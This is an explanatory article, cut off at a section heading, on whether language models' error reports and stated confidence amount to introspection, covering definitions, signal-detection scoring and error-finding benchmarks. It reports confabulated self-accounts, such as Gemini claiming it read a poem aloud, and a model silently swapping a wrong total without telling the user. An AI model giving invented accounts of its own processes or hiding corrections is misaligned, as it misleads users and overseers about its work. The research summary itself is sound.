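# Self-reported error detection and confidence in language models: introspection or pattern matching

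## What a report of an error or of confidence could tell us

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often make statements about errors and certainty. A model may write that a document contains a mistake, that its own last answer was wrong, or that it is 80% sure. Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers study these statements under the headings of metacognition (monitoring and regulating one's own thinking) and introspection (access to one's own internal states). They disagree about what the statements show. Some hold that current models have limited and unreliable access to their own workings, while others hold that the evidence so far cannot rule out simpler explanations, such as patterns in the text.

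Suppose a model reads a company's quarterly report. One table lists sales of 120, 340 and 215 units and gives the total as 765, but the rows add up to 675. The model writes "something is off here" and adds that it is 90% sure.

The model could have relied on surface cues, meaning features of the visible text that would let anyone guess the report without looking inside the model. People who ask a chat model to check a table often have a faulty one, and a model that always answered "something is off" would be right here but wrong about a sound table. The model could also have added up the rows and found a mismatch, using the same ordinary computation it would use for any question about a sum. Or a separate process could have monitored the addition, registered how well it went, and set the model's confidence at 90% accordingly. Only this last kind of process is introspection in the strong sense.

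"Something is off here" is a claim about the document, and a model can get it right without self-knowledge. "90% sure" is about the model's own judgement, but a colleague who had watched the model check a thousand tables could give the same number without any access to its internals.

### How a model produces a report

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the probability, the log-probability, because they can then add the values for the tokens in a sentence instead of multiplying probabilities. If the model gives "675" a probability of 0.9, the log-probability is about −0.105.

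That 0.9 is a different quantity from the "90%" in the model's reply. The model generates the written figure token by token, like the rest of its text, so the two need not match. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used log-probability as the direct measure of a model's grammatical knowledge and found that the model's answers to explicit questions agreed only weakly with that measure.

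A language model turns input text into output probabilities through a series of computational stages called layers. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers for each token. These numbers, called activations, make up its internal state. The model's weights, learned in training, determine how one layer's activations are turned into the next layer's. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from the activations, such as whether an answer is correct. Steering means adding a chosen pattern to the activations while the model runs. It is called concept injection when the pattern represents a concept, such as bread, and researchers test whether the model reports the change. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training on selected examples.

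### Rival definitions of introspection

Researchers don't agree on what "metacognition" and "introspection" mean. In a survey of the field, *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found that many papers use "metacognition" for any case in which a model reflects on a draft and revises it, while others reserve it for an evaluation that draws on internal representations. Definitions of introspection are more careful, but they differ widely in what they require. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the model and its table and still disagree about whether the model introspected.

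The most permissive definition of introspection comes from Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, who call it "lightweight". Under this definition, a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. They applied it to two cases. In the first, they asked one of Google's Gemini models for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The model said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing, and they attributed the account to mimicry of human writers. In the second, they asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest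 land animals on Earth and answered LOW. At a high temperature, it wrote of hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal kind of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the answer. They offer it as an illustration and make no claim about how often such answers are right.

The table can easily pass this test. Suppose the model writes out the addition in clean steps, reads them over, and then writes "90%". If the model's internal state strongly favored 675 over other totals, that state shaped the steps, and the steps shaped the figure. The report then passes as long as the figure is accurate.

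It fails under the criteria of Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Lindsey also asks for accuracy, and adds three conditions:

- Grounding: the report must depend causally on the very thing it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a transformer-based language model is correct, but it may have picked the phrase up in training without inspecting anything.
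- Internality: the influence must not run through the model's own written output. This excludes the model that read over its tidy working. It also excludes a model that notices it has been talked out of its safety rules by looking at its odd replies.
- Metacognitive representation: the model must register a fact about its own state before the words come out.

Lindsey explains the last of these with a thought experiment. Researchers stimulate neurons that push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", as almost any reply would, and the stimulation then makes it say "love". The sentence is true and has an internal cause, but the model had not recognised anything about itself before it produced that word. Lindsey therefore asks whether the model notices an unexpected thought, because a push towards "love" does not by itself produce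 a "yes". In his experiments, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed such a test about 20% of the time at the best settings, and he concedes that this is only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies the same criteria to a different injection task and argues for interpreting its results as metacognitive in a functional sense.

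The table model can meet the internality condition by giving its 90% at once, without written working. It would still have to meet the definition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025). There, Song, Lederman and colleagues object to the lightweight account with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping patient's temperature, wakes them, shows them the thermometer and asks whether they have a fever. The patient answers correctly, and a causal chain runs from the fever to the answer, but nobody would call it introspection. They propose that a system introspects when it gets information about its internal states by a process that may make mistakes but is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same or less computation. The table model fails this test if a second model of the same size, given the same rows and answer, could judge just as well how likely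 the answer is to be right. For a sum of three numbers, the second model probably could.

The definition needs its clause about the outsider's resources. In normal running, a model's activations are a fixed function of its text and its weights, so an outsider with both and enough computing power could work out every activation. Privileged access, the ability to report on oneself more accurately than an outsider who sees the same text, is therefore always relative to an outsider with limited resources. Researchers have to specify that outsider in each test, because any model can look introspective when compared with a weak one.

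*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) defines introspection as reasoning over the model's own policy, roughly what it would do in a given situation, and reports that frontier models have privileged access of this sort. Lindsey prefers to call that self-modelling and reserve "introspection" for access to present states. Stated confidence can fit either description. "90% sure" can mean that the model gets nine in ten tables like this one right, which is a fact about its dispositions, or that this particular sum came out clearly, which is a fact about its current state.

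### The demand for a second-order process

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) give the strictest definition in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. They accept that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not that it is sufficient. They point out that every computation in a language model runs over hidden states, including sentiment analysis of film reviews, which nobody considers introspection. They therefore also require second-order computation, meaning that the report must come from a representation about another representation, with content such as "my answer was produced by guessing".

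Singh and colleagues draw a comparison with reflection in programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on those descriptions. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, always use their hidden states, but it is an open question whether they ever also represent those states in this way. Accurate reports cannot settle the question. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a state exceeds a threshold, which could catch interventions reliably without monitoring anything.

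A similar rule would work for the table. Suppose the model writes "90% sure" whenever its activations favour one total over all others by a certain margin. The report is accurate, and a causal process inside the model links it to the state it describes. With a well-chosen margin, it might even outperform an outside predictor that uses as little compute. It would comfortably pass Comșa and Shanahan's test but fail Singh and colleagues', because the signal that produced the answer also produced the confidence, and no further process evaluated either.

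Singh and colleagues name several kinds of evidence for a second-order process, though they think further evidence could overturn any of it. A state that means "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, not just one. Later stages of the model should use it as information about the processing, for instance to hedge an answer. Researchers should also be able to separate the state from the cue that usually triggers it. For example, a state that is supposed to represent an intervention should not appear when activations are large for some other reason. Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

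One objection is that people might not meet this standard either. According to some respected theories, people learn about their own minds largely through the same inferences they use to understand others, and Comșa and Shanahan base their definition on these theories. Singh and colleagues criticise the claim that a model has a dedicated capacity to inspect its own hidden states, but they do not dispute that self-knowledge by inference exists. They also acknowledge that the researchers they criticise define their terms functionally and do not assert that models have this dedicated capacity. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what phrases like "introspective awareness" encourage readers to believe, but there is still a factual question about what goes on inside the model.

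### First-order and second-order confidence

In 2017, the neuroscientists Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw drew the same contrast precisely for confidence. First-order confidence comes directly from the signal that produced the answer, so stronger support for 675 means higher confidence. Second-order confidence comes from a partly independent evaluation of that answer.

First-order and second-order confidence can differ when the model makes a mistake. If it slips in the hundreds column and arrives at 575 with strong support, first-order confidence will be high, because the same faulty signal produces both the answer and the confidence. A second-order evaluation, such as a rough estimate that the total should be near 700, could lower that confidence. If a system chooses between two answers, always picks the better supported one and bases its confidence on that support alone, its confidence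 can never fall below 50%. It can therefore express uncertainty, but it cannot indicate that the answer it just gave is probably wrong. People often make that judgment about their own actions, as when a typist knows a key was wrong before looking at the screen.

This consequence is harder to exploit with language models. Sampling sometimes picks a token that the model rated as unlikely, and the first-order signal alone is then enough to detect the error. After writing an answer, the model also processes it along with everything before it, so a model that writes "wait, that's wrong" may simply have redone the calculation. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) applies Fleming and Daw's framework to models that are allowed to decline to answer, and describes its results as consistent with a second-order signal but not proof of one.

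*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) contrasts first-person metacognition, in which the model reads out how concentrated its own beliefs are over the possible answers, with third-person knowledge of how well it tends to perform. First-person metacognition in this sense need not be second-order. A model that bases its confidence on the spread of its own answers uses internal information, but that information may be only the signal that produced the answer.

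### Lessons from studies of people

Psychologists had already met these problems in people by 1977, when Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed studies in which people explained their own behaviour and got it wrong. In one, shoppers who compared a row of clothes chose the rightmost item four times as often as the leftmost. They said they chose it for the quality of its fabric, and when the experimenters asked about position, they denied that it had mattered. Psychologists call this confabulation, a sincere, plausible explanation that does not come from the process it is meant to explain. Gemini's account of reading its poem aloud has the same form, but language models also have a great deal of human introspection in their training text to imitate.

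In a study where word lists influenced people's later answers, Nisbett and Wilson also asked outside observers to guess which words would have an effect. The guesses correlated with what the subjects believed had influenced them, but not with the actual effects. Subjects and observers were apparently drawing on the same common-sense theories about what influences people. Both groups did badly, but a model could lack privileged access and still give useful reports if it judged the accuracy of its sums very well, though no better than an outside model did.

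People's judgements about their own memory have a related weakness, because they can rest on cues such as familiarity instead of on the memory itself, as the psychologist Asher Koriat argued in 1997. A model that wrote "90%" because quarterly sales tables are common in its training text would be making the same kind of judgement, and would report the same confidence about a familiar-looking table that it had misread.

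### Whether a model could introspect at all

*Missing the Subject* also gives a philosophical reason not to attribute introspection to current models, whatever their scores. Zakharova argues that introspection yields self-knowledge and so needs a subject that lasts through the process, and that a conversation with a chatbot has no such subject. Different machines may handle successive turns, which are linked only by a transcript that the system rereads at each step. Zakharova compares the result to a fictional character's diary, which can be rich and convincing even though no one introspects in it. Zakharova makes this argument while granting that models may have rich internal representations.

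Zakharova's next argument allows that a subject could exist for only a moment. When I notice that I am hungry, I cannot sensibly wonder whether the hungry person is me. But a model that infers its sampling temperature from a sentence it wrote can be wrong about whose temperature it is, because the sentence is public and the same inference would work on another model's sentence. Zakharova also objects that if monitoring one's states and using the result to guide behaviour were enough for introspection, a network of thermostats would come close to introspecting.

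Comșa and Shanahan anticipate part of this. They agree that one model could take over another's conversation and continue it as if it had been there from the start, so they asked for the sentence and the verdict within a single response, which they treat as one operation of one entity. Their account draws on a functional definition by the philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, under which a system introspects when it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. The definition leaves open whether the system has any conscious experience.

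The argument from public text is the strongest of these, and it counts heavily against the temperature example. It is much weaker against a report whose cause never appears in the text, as in concept injection. The argument from the missing subject is about what counts as self-knowledge. Someone deciding whether to recheck a table doesn't have to settle that question, because a functional notion is enough for them. They need a reliable link from the model's state to its report and some idea of whether an outsider could have done as well.

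### Accuracy and origin

We can test whether a model's error reports are accurate without looking inside the model. We give it tables, some with wrong totals, and count how often "something is off here" is true. Confidence needs two measurements, which Liu and colleagues keep separate. Sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and calibration is how well it matches the actual success rate. A model that reports 90% confidence on every table and gets nine in ten right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help us find the tables it got wrong.

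The source of the accuracy affects how far one can rely on a good score. If the warnings rest on surface cues such as clumsy formatting, they will stop when a wrong total appears in a neat table. If the confidence is first-order, it will stay high when the model strongly favours a wrong total, whereas a working second-order process would lower it. As Song and colleagues observe, a self-report without privileged access is no different in practice from an external evaluator's verdict, so a user may as well choose whichever evaluator is cheaper or more accurate, which for column totals is a spreadsheet formula.

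## Testing whether a model finds errors in documents

When researchers plant an error in a document, they know where it is, so a model's claim to have found it is the easiest of its reports to check. A correct claim could still rest on surface cues, and a model that guesses from them will score well on a badly designed test. Errors in a model's own output need a different set-up because nobody chose them in advance.

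### Building the test

A tester starts with documents that the model has not trained on. If the model has trained on the published report, it may flag an altered total because it memorized the original, without adding up the figures. Recent or private documents are less likely to be in the training data. Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2025), in *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, took most of their documents from 2025 or late 2024 and added a private set of reports on bond deals. For old books, they searched large public training collections for sample lines from the text.

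Next, the tester adds errors of types chosen in advance, such as a wrong sum, a false statement or a reference to the wrong table, and records exactly which passages conflict. The errors' positions should also vary, since a model may handle the start of a long document better than the end.

The unaltered copy of each document then serves as a control, because it shows how often the model reports an error where there is none. But only the flawed copy has been edited, so the tester adds a third copy that is edited but correct. In the sales table, the total is 765 in the flawed copy and 675 in the clean one. For the third copy, the tester keeps the total of 765 and changes the last row from 215 to 305, which makes the total correct. A model that flags 765 in the flawed copy and accepts it in the third has very probably compared the total with the rows, and hasn't just reacted to an unusual number.

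The tester also has to choose between asking the model to find errors and seeing whether it mentions them unprompted. "Check this report for mistakes" tests whether the model can find errors when asked. "Summarise this report" tests whether it mentions errors it comes across during another task, which is closer to how many people use a chat model. The model may not report errors at the same rate in both cases. If the tester does ask for errors, the instructions should make "no errors found" an acceptable answer.

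A model that only answers "yes, there is an error" can be right by luck. For example, it might flag a report because of an odd date in the header and miss the planted error, a wrong total. The tester therefore requires the model to quote the conflicting passages word for word and explain the conflict, and gives credit only when these match the planted error. The scoring has to cover the clean documents as well as the flawed ones.

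### Hits, false alarms and readiness to say yes

Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from radar research in the 1950s, suits this task well. A hit is a flawed document that the model flags, and a false alarm is a clean document that it flags. The hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F both depend on how well the model distinguishes flawed documents from clean ones and on how readily it flags documents in general. For example, a model that flags every document has a perfect hit rate even though it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds.

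To separate the two, the theory treats every document as producing some amount of evidence for an error. Clean documents produce varying amounts, spread out in a bell curve. Flawed documents produce a bell curve of the same width, shifted upwards. The model says yes whenever the evidence passes a threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d prime"). The position of the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the curves, is the criterion, c. Both follow from the two rates:

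d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the model can't distinguish the two kinds of document. If c is negative, the model is biased towards answering yes, and if c is positive, towards answering no.

Suppose two models each read 100 flawed and 100 clean documents.

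| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed documents flagged | 80 | 60 |
| Clean documents flagged | 40 | 10 |
| z(H) | 0.842 | 0.253 |
| z(F) | −0.253 | −1.282 |
| d′ | about 1.10 | about 1.53 |
| c | −0.29 | 0.51 |

Model B is the better detector, even though it finds fewer errors. Model A catches 20 more flawed documents because its threshold is looser. The theory predicts that if B's threshold were loosened until it also flagged 40 clean documents, B would catch 90 of the flawed ones. If A's threshold were tightened until it flagged only 10 clean documents, as B does, A would catch about 43 of the flawed ones.

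The difference matters more when errors are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 company reports contain a mistake. At the rates in the table, model A flags 40 of the flawed reports and 380 of the 950 sound ones, so fewer than one in ten of its warnings is right. Model B flags 30 flawed reports and 95 sound ones, so nearly one in four of its warnings is right. Researchers call the share of warnings that are right precision, and they call the hit rate on planted errors recall. Unlike d′, precision changes with the proportion of flawed documents even when the detector stays the same.

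With 100 documents of each kind, the gap of 0.44 between the two d′ values has a standard error of about 0.29 (treating the two sets of results as independent), so chance could easily have produced it. At the same rates, the gap would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance with about 160 documents of each kind. The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count of flagged documents and 1 to each total.

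Published results rarely allow this calculation, but *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026), a study of open models for legal review, includes a full table of right and wrong verdicts. The models read a contract and a statement, then decided whether the contract supports the statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Qwen-3.5 4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, caught 154 of 220 contradictions (70%) and wrongly labelled 211 of about 1,870 other items as contradictions (11%). Its d′ was about 1.74, better than either model in the example, but only 42% of its contradiction verdicts were right because contradictions made up about a tenth of the items. False alarms were more common when the contract didn't mention the statement (16%) than when it supported the statement (7%). The models only had to judge a given statement, which is easier than searching a whole document for errors.

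### FIND: planted errors in long professional documents

Lovering and colleagues built the most thorough test of open search so far, a benchmark called FIND (Finding INconsistencies in Documents). It has 375 test documents and 125 development documents, each with an error that a financial expert inserted by hand. The documents include US labour statistics, company filings, municipal bond disclosures, reports on pending bond deals and non-fiction books. Their median length is 35,000 tokens, and a quarter are longer than 78,000. Each error took an average of two hours to create, annotate and review.

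The test set contains 204 numeric errors, 63 non-numeric errors and 108 structural errors. In one numeric error, a school district's enrolment table gives a total of 5,155, but the rows add up to 5,208. In one non-numeric error, a sentence lists revenue expected more than a year away under short-term liabilities. In one structural error, a paragraph on people who can only find part-time work refers the reader to a table that covers occupations.

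Lovering and colleagues asked eleven models to list every inconsistency in a document and quote the evidence for each. They asked for a list because the original authors had also made mistakes, and a model limited to one answer might have reported one of those instead of the planted error. Another model, GPT-4.1, then judged whether anything on the list matched the planted error, so the main score is recall. GPT-4.1's verdicts agreed almost perfectly with human ones on a sample of 200 responses.

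GPT-5 came first with 64%, closely followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 61%. The two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, each managed 6%. Both leading models did worst on structural errors:

| Type of error | Errors in test set | GPT-5 recall | Gemini 2.5 Pro recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 204 | 68% | 67% |
| Non-numeric | 63 | 70% | 65% |
| Structural | 108 | 54% | 48% |

Some structural errors are omissions, which leave the model with no second passage to compare. This may explain part of the gap. For GPT-5, however, the gap was not statistically significant after Lovering and colleagues adjusted for document length and source.

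Recall was more clearly related to document length. After the same kind of adjustment, both leading models' recall was 2.6 percentage points lower for every additional 10,000 tokens. GPT-5 found 87% of the errors in the labour reports, which average 10,000 tokens, and 43% in the bond disclosures, which average 123,000. Lovering and colleagues point out that this is a correlation, as they did not lengthen the same document and test it again.

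Surprisingly, many of the suggestions that matched no planted error identified real errors. Lovering and colleagues ran GPT-5 on 50 unaltered computational linguistics papers from arXiv, an online archive of research papers. It made 208 suggestions. Twelve were errors that the papers' authors corrected in later versions. Lovering and colleagues judged 136 of the remaining 196 to be real inconsistencies that the authors had missed. In one paper, a results table gave a model an F1 score of 63.66, although F1 is an average of precision and recall, which were 43.24 and 48.07. None of the errors overturned a paper's conclusions. On the FIND documents, about 52% of the suggestions that experts graded were real.

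These precision figures are less reliable than they look because the graders often disagreed. Two of the benchmark's authors graded the arXiv suggestions and agreed on only 68% of them before discussing the rest. The financial experts who graded the other documents agreed on 59%. Lovering and colleagues argue that a tool with modest precision is still useful because inconsistencies are hard to find but easy to verify. The disagreement among their graders suggests that verifying them was fairly hard.

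OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and has replaced it several times since, so its 64% is best read as a result for models of that year.

### Contracts, web pages and logic puzzles

*ContractScrub* (Bang, Fielding and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test of "scrubbing", lawyers' term for the final check of an agreement. Experienced lawyers prepared contracts with misused defined terms, wrong cross-references and inconsistent wording. Leading models did surprisingly poorly, although they score well on general benchmarks that seem to need the same skills.

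Bang and colleagues report macro-average recall. They calculate recall for each category of error and then average the categories, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. In their August 2026 version, one model reaches 0.75. The abstract of *ContractScrub* for the machine-learning conference ICML reports only one model above 0.60, so any figure for "the best model" on this benchmark needs to include the paper's version. Even the model that scored 0.75 missed, on average, a quarter of the errors in each category, on work that lawyers regard as routine.

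*XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), an October study of a model specialised in Japanese law, includes a harder review task. The models commented on template contracts from government bodies, and graders checked the comments against lists of points drawn from official commentary. Anthropic's Claude Opus covered 47.5% of the points, and the open models covered between 17% and 27%. Many of the points concern clauses that are unfair to one side, or their consequences for a start-up, so a low score reflects missing legal judgement as much as missed contradictions.

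Real documents contain other mistakes and ambiguities. Sileo (2025), in *Logic Haystacks*, avoided these by generating simple English sentences that each translate exactly into formal logic. A theorem prover, a program that checks logical consequences, confirmed that the text contained no contradiction. Sileo then picked a further statement that contradicted the text. For example, "Mary is not rich" contradicts "Everyone who is happy is rich" and "Mary is happy" taken together. To make sure there was only one right answer, he kept only cases where removing any one of the contradicting sentences removed the contradiction.

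The models had to identify the sentences that caused the contradiction. When two sentences together caused it, no model scored above 20% in a text of 1,024 sentences, and scores had already fallen sharply at 128. The same models did much better when Sileo replaced the surrounding sentences with lines from Paul Graham's essays, which are easy to tell apart from the logic sentences. They did much worse when he hid the contradicted statement in the text instead of pointing it out. Sileo tested small and mid-sized models from 2024, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, along with Meta's Llama 3 family, so the scores are out of date. The comparison between kinds of surrounding text is still useful because it suggests that a test which hides an error in unrelated text can make a model look far more capable than it is.

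Contradictions also occur between documents. In *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026) assembled ConfRAG, a set of 1,814 real questions, each with an average of 9.58 paragraphs from the web. For 57.2% of the questions, the paragraphs openly contradict each other. Models have to group the competing answers, cover all of them and give the reasons behind each. Yuan and colleagues found substantial shortcomings in models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from 2025. Nobody planted these conflicts, so models can't detect them from signs that text was inserted or altered. The more than 700 questions without a contradiction could also be used to measure the false-alarm rate, which most other tests don't report.

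### Finding an error by solving the problem again

A wrong solution can be internally consistent, in which case comparing its passages won't expose the error. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, came across such errors without looking for them. They collected 50 unpublished, research-level problems in theoretical physics from experts, each with a numerical answer, and gave them to AI agents. GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web, ended up with 49 right.

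Astra's score looked lower at first because several more of its answers disagreed with the experts' solutions. When Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts about these cases, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the experts corrected them, Astra's answers in all of these cases turned out to be right.

Astra did not report any of these errors. It solved the problem, and people noticed the mismatch and worked out which answer was wrong. Solving a problem afresh can catch mistakes that the wording doesn't reveal. A model that adds up the rows of the sales table likewise finds that the total is wrong.

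When a model disagrees with an answer key, the disagreement is stronger evidence of an error in the key if the model is more accurate. Suppose that the model and the key make mistakes independently, and that the key is right 90% of the time. If the model is right 98% of the time, the key is wrong and the model right in about five out of six disagreements. If the model is right only 70% of the time, this is true of fewer than one in five. When the model and the key make the same mistake, they don't disagree, so this check can't show that the remaining answers are correct.

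Chandra and colleagues also ran the agents without web access. In that setting, Astra did report faults unprompted, rejecting two problems as impossible to solve. Both were solvable, and Astra could solve almost all the others. This is the closest these studies come to testing unprompted error reports. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a model can be good at solving problems and still misjudge whether one is faulty.

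### How these tests mislead

Documents assumed to be free of errors often contain them. Half of the 50 arXiv papers in Lovering and colleagues' study were controls, chosen without regard to whether they contained a known error. GPT-5 made 4.4 suggestions per control paper, and the graders accepted 72% of them, or about three real errors per paper. A tester who assumed the control papers were sound would have counted all of these as false alarms, and the most careful model would have appeared to raise the most false alarms.

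Sileo's use of a theorem prover avoids this problem by guaranteeing a consistent text, but the language is very artificial. With ordinary documents, it takes less work to score only the passage that the tester altered. A flag on that passage counts as a hit in the flawed copy and a false alarm in the clean copy. Anything the model writes about the rest of the document is not scored.

Planted errors can also read oddly. Someone who changes one sentence in a finished document may leave a shift in tone or an implausible figure, and a model can pick up on that without noticing that the sentence contradicts the rest of the document. The risk is probably greater when language models plant the errors. In *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), language models both generated and validated contradictions in contracts before experts reviewed them. For one of the test sets in *ConflictRAG* (2026), GPT-4o inserted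 conflicts into question-and-answer material. People checked 100 samples and found 91% of them correct. The researchers warned of artefacts from the insertion and based their main conclusions on other data. A simple check is to show the model the altered passage alone. If it still flags the passage, something in the passage itself gave the error away. The model may have recognised a plain falsehood, as with the long-term revenue listed under short-term liabilities, or it may only have noticed clumsy wording.

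Results on natural errors give some idea of how much planted errors overstate a model's ability. Lovering and colleagues tested models on 45 financial reports containing errors that analysts had discovered. GPT-5 found three of the errors, or 7%, and the best model found 11%. In 25 arXiv papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, GPT-5 found that mistake in 12. The financial errors were harder than the planted ones, since most involved sums over long tables, with an average of 19 pieces of evidence compared with about five. Professional reviewers had also missed them. Planting alone therefore can't explain the drop from 64% on planted errors to 7%, but anyone who plans to use a model on published accounts should expect something nearer the lower figure. Training on planted errors seems to have a similar limit. *XLaw-JP-27B* was trained to spot one-sided terms inserted into 322 sound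 contract clauses, but the skill did not carry over to the review points drawn from official commentary.

The wording of the prompt can also distort the results. Sileo told the models that a contradiction existed and how many sentences were responsible, which is fair in a test of locating errors but doesn't show whether a model would have suspected one. Lovering and colleagues asked for "any contradictions or inconsistencies" and allowed an empty answer, although every document in FIND had at least one error. In signal detection terms, a prompt that implies an error shifts the criterion towards yes. Hits and false alarms then both rise, while sensitivity (d′) may not change, so a test that counts only hits will show an improvement.

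Many published scores have this weakness because they give recall without false alarms. FIND's main results don't include a false-alarm rate, so d′ can't be calculated from them. They do show that models differ in how many suggestions they make. Google's small open model Gemma 3 27B made 4.7 suggestions per document and found 23% of the planted errors, while GPT-5 made 3.2 and found 64%. Gemini 2.5 Pro made 5.1, and its recall was only three percentage points below GPT-5's. Its extra suggestions may be other real errors, or they may reflect a looser threshold. Lovering and colleagues graded precision only for GPT-5, so the recall figures don't show whether GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro is the better detector.

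## Testing whether a model notices its own mistakes and changes to its own words

A model that finds errors in other people's documents can still miss errors in its own answers. Suppose it adds up the sales table itself, misreads 340 as 240 and writes 575. If something about the table's layout caused the misreading, the model will probably misread the figure again when it checks, and get 575 again. A different model would be a better checker, even if it were no better at arithmetic, because it would tend to make different mistakes.

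The wrong answer also influences what the model writes next. Language models learn to continue a text in the way it began, and most texts that state a total then draw conclusions from it. In 2024, Muru Zhang and colleagues found that after a model makes a false statement, its later words often agree with that statement.

Researchers tend to use "self-correction" for four different abilities: detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the step that went wrong, correcting the answer, and telling the user. A model can have one without the others. Suppose a model adds up the rows of a table and gets 575, but the correct total is 675. If it adds them again and gets 675, it has corrected its answer, even if it never registered that 575 was wrong. If it then swaps in 675 without comment, a user who has already copied 575 into a presentation won't know that the number was wrong. Many benchmarks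 score only the final answer, so they measure correction and provide little evidence about the other three abilities.

### Early failures and a retest

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), Jie Huang and colleagues had models answer a question, criticise the answer and then revise it, with no outside hint about whether the answer was right. The models often changed right answers to wrong ones, and their scores often fell.

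In the same year, Gladys Tyen and colleagues studied where this process fails. Their benchmark, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle, and the model has to identify the first wrong step. Models of the time did this badly, but they could fix a mistake when told where it was, so the main obstacle seemed to be finding it.

Results have changed with the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran BIG-Bench Mistake again in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* The table gives the percentage of first errors found by four of the models they tested. GPT-4 and o3 are OpenAI models from 2023 and 2025. The two Qwen3 models are the same size, but only the "Thinking" version reasons at length.

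| Task | GPT-4 | Qwen3-30B Instruct | Qwen3-30B Thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets in the right order | 17.1 | 15.2 | 38.1 | 88.7 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 57.2 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 91.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 92.0 |
| Sorting words | 35.0 | 2.8 | 50.8 | 64.3 |

The average rises from about 40% for GPT-4 to 84% for o3. Long reasoning seems to account for only part of such gains, since it made almost no difference to the Qwen3 pair's results on arithmetic and shuffled objects. One reasoning model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, did worse than GPT-4 on logical deduction and word sorting.

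Von Recum and colleagues take these results as a sign that reasoning models can identify their own errors. But BIG-Bench Mistake gives every model the same ready-made solutions, so the scores measure how well a model checks someone else's reasoning.

Their main experiment comes closer to testing self-monitoring. They collected chains of thought, the steps a reasoning model writes before its answer, from nine open models on problems that all nine had solved. They then altered each chain at one of five points and had the same model continue from there. Some alterations added a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact, while others inserted random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The models nearly always recovered, although early alterations did more damage and smaller models recovered less well.

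When models recovered, they often wrote short expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning chain without changing its content, these expressions became rarer and accuracy fell. Whether a model doubts its reasoning therefore depends partly on the style in which that reasoning is written.

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* that models without this training can also recover. They stopped each model after the first 100 tokens of a solution, had another model change a number, an operator or a key phrase, and let the first model finish. Without being prompted to check anything, Llama 3.3 70B still solved 43.1% of the school word problems in GSM8K, down from 96.4%. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell only from 96.4% to 89.3%,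 while that of the three models below 30 billion parameters fell to around 10%.

Some of the altered steps directly contradicted the question. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama wrote that "the problem states she receives 1.2 times her regular rate" and corrected the error. It could do this by comparing the solution with the question. A model that had itself misread the rate as 1.5 would be less likely to catch the error, because it might well misread the question again.

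### The same error in the model's words and in the user's

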